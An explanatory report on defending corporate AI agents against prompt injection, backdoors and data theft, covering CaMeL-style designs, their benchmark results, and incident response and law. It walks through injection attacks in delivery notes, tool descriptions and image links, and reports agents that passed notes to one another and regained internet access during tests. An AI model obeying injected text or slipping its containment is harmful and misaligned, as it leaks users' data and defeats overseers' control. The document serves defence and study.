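Cesarano and Monperrus suggest shrinking the part that can't be verified. Preparing the data, converting the file and compressing the weights can give the same output every time, so an auditor can repeat those steps and compare hashes. That leaves the training itself, where special hardware could attest which program ran. Such attestation doesn't yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs, and it wouldn't show that the training data was clean.

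The versioning gap concerns parts that work only with particular versions of other parts. A search index depends on the embedding model that built it, and a prompt template depends on how the main model tends to format its answers. No package manager records these dependencies. A firm can't restore a hosted model that the provider has replaced, even if it can restore its own old template. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public list of changes.

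Poor observability makes such changes hard to trace. Suppose the purchasing assistant's answers get worse in the same two weeks that the firm rebuilds its search index, tightens a guardrail and edits the prompt. Nothing crashes, and response times look normal. The firm can find the cause only if it has labelled every answer with the versions of the model, template, index and guardrail used to produce it.

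Traceability means being able to list everything that went into a component and everything made from it. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators. They recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible, but no record listed all those models. Bills of materials describe individual components but don't show which were made from which. Developers also have reasons not to publish that information, such as protecting trade secrets and avoiding lawsuits.

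Checking records is still worthwhile because it catches many simple substitutions. But neither records nor backdoor scanners can establish that a model is safe, so cautious designers assume that it may misbehave.

### Permissions, isolation and approval

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. An assistant that answers questions about contracts needs to read contracts but not delete them. Isolation puts a barrier around the program, for example by running it in a sandbox that can reach only a few approved network addresses. Both still work when an attacker has completely deceived the model, because ordinary software enforces the limits.

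Some actions, such as paying an invoice, are too useful to forbid and too risky to allow automatically. The system can prepare these actions and wait for a person to approve them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a system of permissions and approvals by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work, as if the model were already fully compromised. This prevented a well-trained model from making the permissions look more effective than they were. The study simulated the human approver, so its results can show how many legitimate tasks approval would allow, but not whether a busy employee would notice a bad request.

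An AI system is most exposed to data theft by prompt injection when it can read private data, read text from outsiders and send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Without private data there is little to steal, without outside text the attacker has no easy way to give the system instructions, and without a way to send information out the data stays inside. A designer can therefore block this kind of theft by removing whichever ability the task needs least.

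### Removing one permission from the purchasing assistant

The purchasing assistant has all three abilities, since it reads contracts, reads suppliers' emails and delivery notes, and can email anyone. Suppose the firm sets its mail server to reject any message the assistant sends outside the company. The table shows what would then happen to attacks like those in earlier sections.

| Attack | Result | Reason |
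|---|---|---|
| A delivery note tells the assistant to forward a contract | Fails | The server rejects the outside address |
| A competitor poses as a supplier and asks for prices | Fails | The assistant can't reply to outsiders |
| A backdoored model emails a contract when it sees its trigger | Fails | The server rejects the outside address |
| An altered mail adapter copies every email to a stranger | Fails | The server checks the copies too, if they pass through it |
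| A currency converter's description asks for contract text as input | Can still work | The data leaves through the converter |
| An image link in the reply contains private data, as in EchoLeak | Can still work | The employee's browser sends the data |
| A malicious library steals passwords | Can still work | The code opens its own network connection |
| A backdoored model misstates a penalty clause | Can still work | The attack doesn't need to send anything out |

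The first four attacks fail even if nobody recognises them. The server has to enforce the rule, because an altered adapter could ignore a rule in its own code. To stop the next three, the firm would also have to close the other ways out by blocking outside images and running the converter and libraries in a sandbox with restricted network access. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an injected prompt can still send sensitive data from a sandbox by email if email is permitted.

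The restriction also stops the assistant from answering real suppliers. The firm could allow messages to known suppliers' addresses, but an attacker who had taken over the steel supplier's mailbox could then receive those messages. Having an employee approve each outside message would preserve more of the service but take up the employee's time.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an agent work with outside text without letting that text choose the agent's actions. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, with one model to plan and another to read. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. If the employee asked a CaMeL version of the assistant to find the late-delivery terms and email them to the warehouse manager, it would work like this:

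1. A planning model sees her request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the documents. It writes a short program that searches the files, extracts the terms and emails them to the manager.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the documents.
3. A second model reads the documents and extracts the terms. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
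5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the recipient and the tags against the firm's rules.

A malicious delivery note can make the reading model in step 3 report the wrong penalty, but it can't add another email, because the planning model never sees the note. If the program had to find the recipient's address in the documents, the note could also supply a false one. As *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains, the split between the models determines which actions can run, but it doesn't protect the data passed to them. The tags and rules are meant to protect that data.

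### Benchmark results and the cost in usefulness

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with several agents working together. They adapted AgentDojo, a standard benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in settings such as banking and travel. One agent received the user's request and passed parts of it to specialised agents. They ran each model on 949 tasks that contained an attack.

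| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Most of the average improvement comes from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the test can't measure how much CaMeL helps it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating that score as proof of immunity, because attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model tested.

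CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks without attacks, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The main cause was that agents had to plan before seeing any data. If a contract refers to an amendment in another folder, an ordinary agent can open it, but a CaMeL agent can open it only if its program already provides for it. This loss may shrink as models get better at planning, although the trend was not consistent across all five models.

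Those tests ran without any rules on data, so they measured only the effect of the split between the models. Adding rules reduces usefulness further. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's rules halved its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. *SPA* (2026), a later design that also plans first, shows a similar loss. Without rules on data, it completed 53% of ordinary tasks, and four of 949 attacks succeeded. With the rules, no attack succeeded, but it completed only 29% of the tasks, mostly because the rules blocked text from an untrusted source from controlling a sensitive tool.

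The benchmark probably understates the benefit of rules on data, which stopped only four attacks and reduced usefulness by 24 points. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, earlier tests of such defences concentrated on attacks that add unwanted actions, which the split already prevents. A firm whose assistant takes bank details from emails has more reason to use such rules than these scores suggest.

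### Remaining gaps and later designs

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, three agents were all running CaMeL, and a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent included the summary, which contained that instruction, in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treated the whole message as a trusted request and added the email to its plan.

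The multi-CaMeL extension sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter keeps all tool output out of the instructions. No attack succeeded in the adapted AgentDojo test. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

The tags can also miss information revealed by which lines of a program run. In a simplified version of an example from Garby and colleagues, a program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the line that removes the mark never runs, so CaMeL doesn't tag the mark as secret. A later line can then email an outsider if the mark is present, which reveals the high balance. An outsider normally can't get the planning model to write such a program, because the model doesn't see the outsider's text, but it might write one by accident.

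CaMeL also leaked information by retrying after a failure. Each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about the secret through whether the rules blocked it, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. Garby and colleagues built a programming language for agents with a computer-checked proof that information can't flow against the rules. The proof doesn't cover exceptions that the programmer states openly or what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. On the banking tasks, their agent was about as useful as CaMeL without rules, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

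*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also uses computer-checked proofs, and proves that for one plan with CaMeL-style tags, no email gets through, whatever the reading model does. An attacker who sees the full text of refused requests can still learn about the private notes, but one who sees only which tool was refused cannot. The paper also shows that tags that follow data but ignore a program's choices are not enough for some plans. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to deal with this, but the proofs don't cover it.

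Other designs try to recover some of the lost usefulness. Fides (2025) plans one action at a time and hides the tools' outputs from the planning model. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that looks for a permitted route when a rule blocks a step. CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, but CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs, so it can enforce a rule such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer" at the start. If a plan breaks a rule, the planning model receives an example of the violation and tries again. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to check them, so it may reject some safe plans.

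### Responding when there is no patch

Even a careful design can fail, and the firm then has to limit the harm without waiting for a permanent fix. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about attackers who use AI agents, gives the usual alternatives to patching: removing the system or adding other protections. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* divides the work into three stages. Applied to a contract that the purchasing assistant has sent to a stranger, they might look like this:

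| Stage | Aim | Possible steps |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Stop the harm | Disable the mail tool and block the delivery note |
| First 24 hours | Cover related cases | Search for similar notes and other leaked files |
| Following days or weeks | Fix the cause | Restrict recipients and redesign how the assistant reads documents |

Microsoft recommends having at least one containment measure that staff can carry out within 60 minutes, before anyone knows the cause. The right measure depends on the system. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) suggests disabling an agent's tools, quarantining the documents that a retrieval system searches, or clearing the memory of a model that stores past conversations.

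However, clearing the memory can destroy evidence. CoSAI recommends making copies before containment, while a post on Microsoft's security blog puts containment before investigation. Staff can usually reconcile the two by switching off the mail tool at once, which erases nothing, and then copying the memory and document index before cleaning them.

Investigators need the user's prompt, the system prompt, the model's name and version, its settings, the documents it retrieved, its tool calls and its exact reply. The original reply may be the only evidence, because a model may answer the same prompt differently the next day. Microsoft warns that privacy settings often limit what a system stores, and recommends deciding what to keep before an incident. The logs will contain private data and need protection.

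Rolling back to an earlier version works well if an update caused the problem and the firm has kept the earlier versions of all the parts that worked together. It won't remove a weakness the earlier model also had, such as a tendency to obey injected instructions. It may also be impossible if the model is hosted and its provider has withdrawn the old version. If the attacker planted a document, the firm has to remove it and rebuild the affected part of the index, whichever model it uses.

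Replacing exposed passwords and keys is often urgent, but many organisations don't do it. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026) reports that 64% of the valid credentials that GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for finding exposed credentials, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. As the article's title suggests, one obstacle is that organisations don't know which programs will stop working when they replace a credential. An inventory of where each key is used would make replacement quicker.

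Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of the repair, with varied tests and a clear condition for ending it, because one successful test proves little about a model. It regards lists of blocked inputs as a temporary measure, since attackers can reword their inputs.

### Incidents that the model causes

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, guidance for developers whose agents exceed their instructions. Its ten practices range from designing controls to informing the public. The document uses "super intelligence", the federal government's current term for AI.

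Several of the practices address problems from OpenAI's July incident. OpenAI's agents had left one another notes in a shared package store, and the agencies recommend single-use infrastructure and limits on how agents communicate. The agencies also tell developers to expect agents to find misconfigurations often. OpenAI's agents regained internet access a day after its tests resumed, and the agencies advise verifying and strengthening containment before restarting.

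The guidance defines a "control incident" as significant action by an agent that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. This excludes incidents caused mainly by prompt injections or deliberate backdoors, because the agent is then following an attacker's instructions. A company that uses AI will probably face those attacks more often than an agent escaping a test, so it needs a plan for both. Many controls, such as restricted network access and a way to stop an agent quickly, help with both.

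### What the law requires

None of these guides is compulsory. The October practices are explicitly voluntary, and the CoSAI and Microsoft documents are recommendations. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US released joint guidance on adopting AI agents, but it too has no legal force of its own.

Existing laws can still require a company to report an incident involving AI. CoSAI lists the main ones:

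- In the US, HIPAA covers breaches of health information, CIRCIA covers cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, and all 50 states have laws on notifying people about data breaches.
- In the EU, the GDPR covers personal data, NIS2 covers critical infrastructure and DORA covers financial institutions.

These duties generally depend on the organisation and the harm, not on whether the cause has a CVE or a patch. If the purchasing assistant leaked employees' personal records, the firm might have to report the leak under the GDPR even if its AI supplier considered the model's behaviour normal.

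Two newer EU laws apply more directly to products. Under the Cyber Resilience Act as adopted in 2024, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027 and include handling vulnerabilities throughout a support period and keeping a software bill of materials, which need not list training data.

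Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents. Most rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules, in some cases until August 2028, so companies should check the amended text for the current dates.

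### Evidence of adoption

There is little evidence that organisations use these measures. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study which found that provenance information on Hugging Face was often incomplete and rarely signed, though practice may have improved since. Robert Saul manages a team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to incidents. In a talk summary published by NIST (2026), he says that organisations are deploying AI faster than they are updating their response plans, but he gives no figures.

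There is better evidence that the technical designs work than that the response plans do. Researchers have tested CaMeL and its successors on benchmarks and proved some of their properties. The benchmarks don't measure how often employees would switch off a defence that refuses too many ordinary requests. Microsoft's guidance lists conditions for success, such as containment within an hour, but reports no results from organisations that have met them. The October practices are less than two months old, so they don't have much of a record yet.
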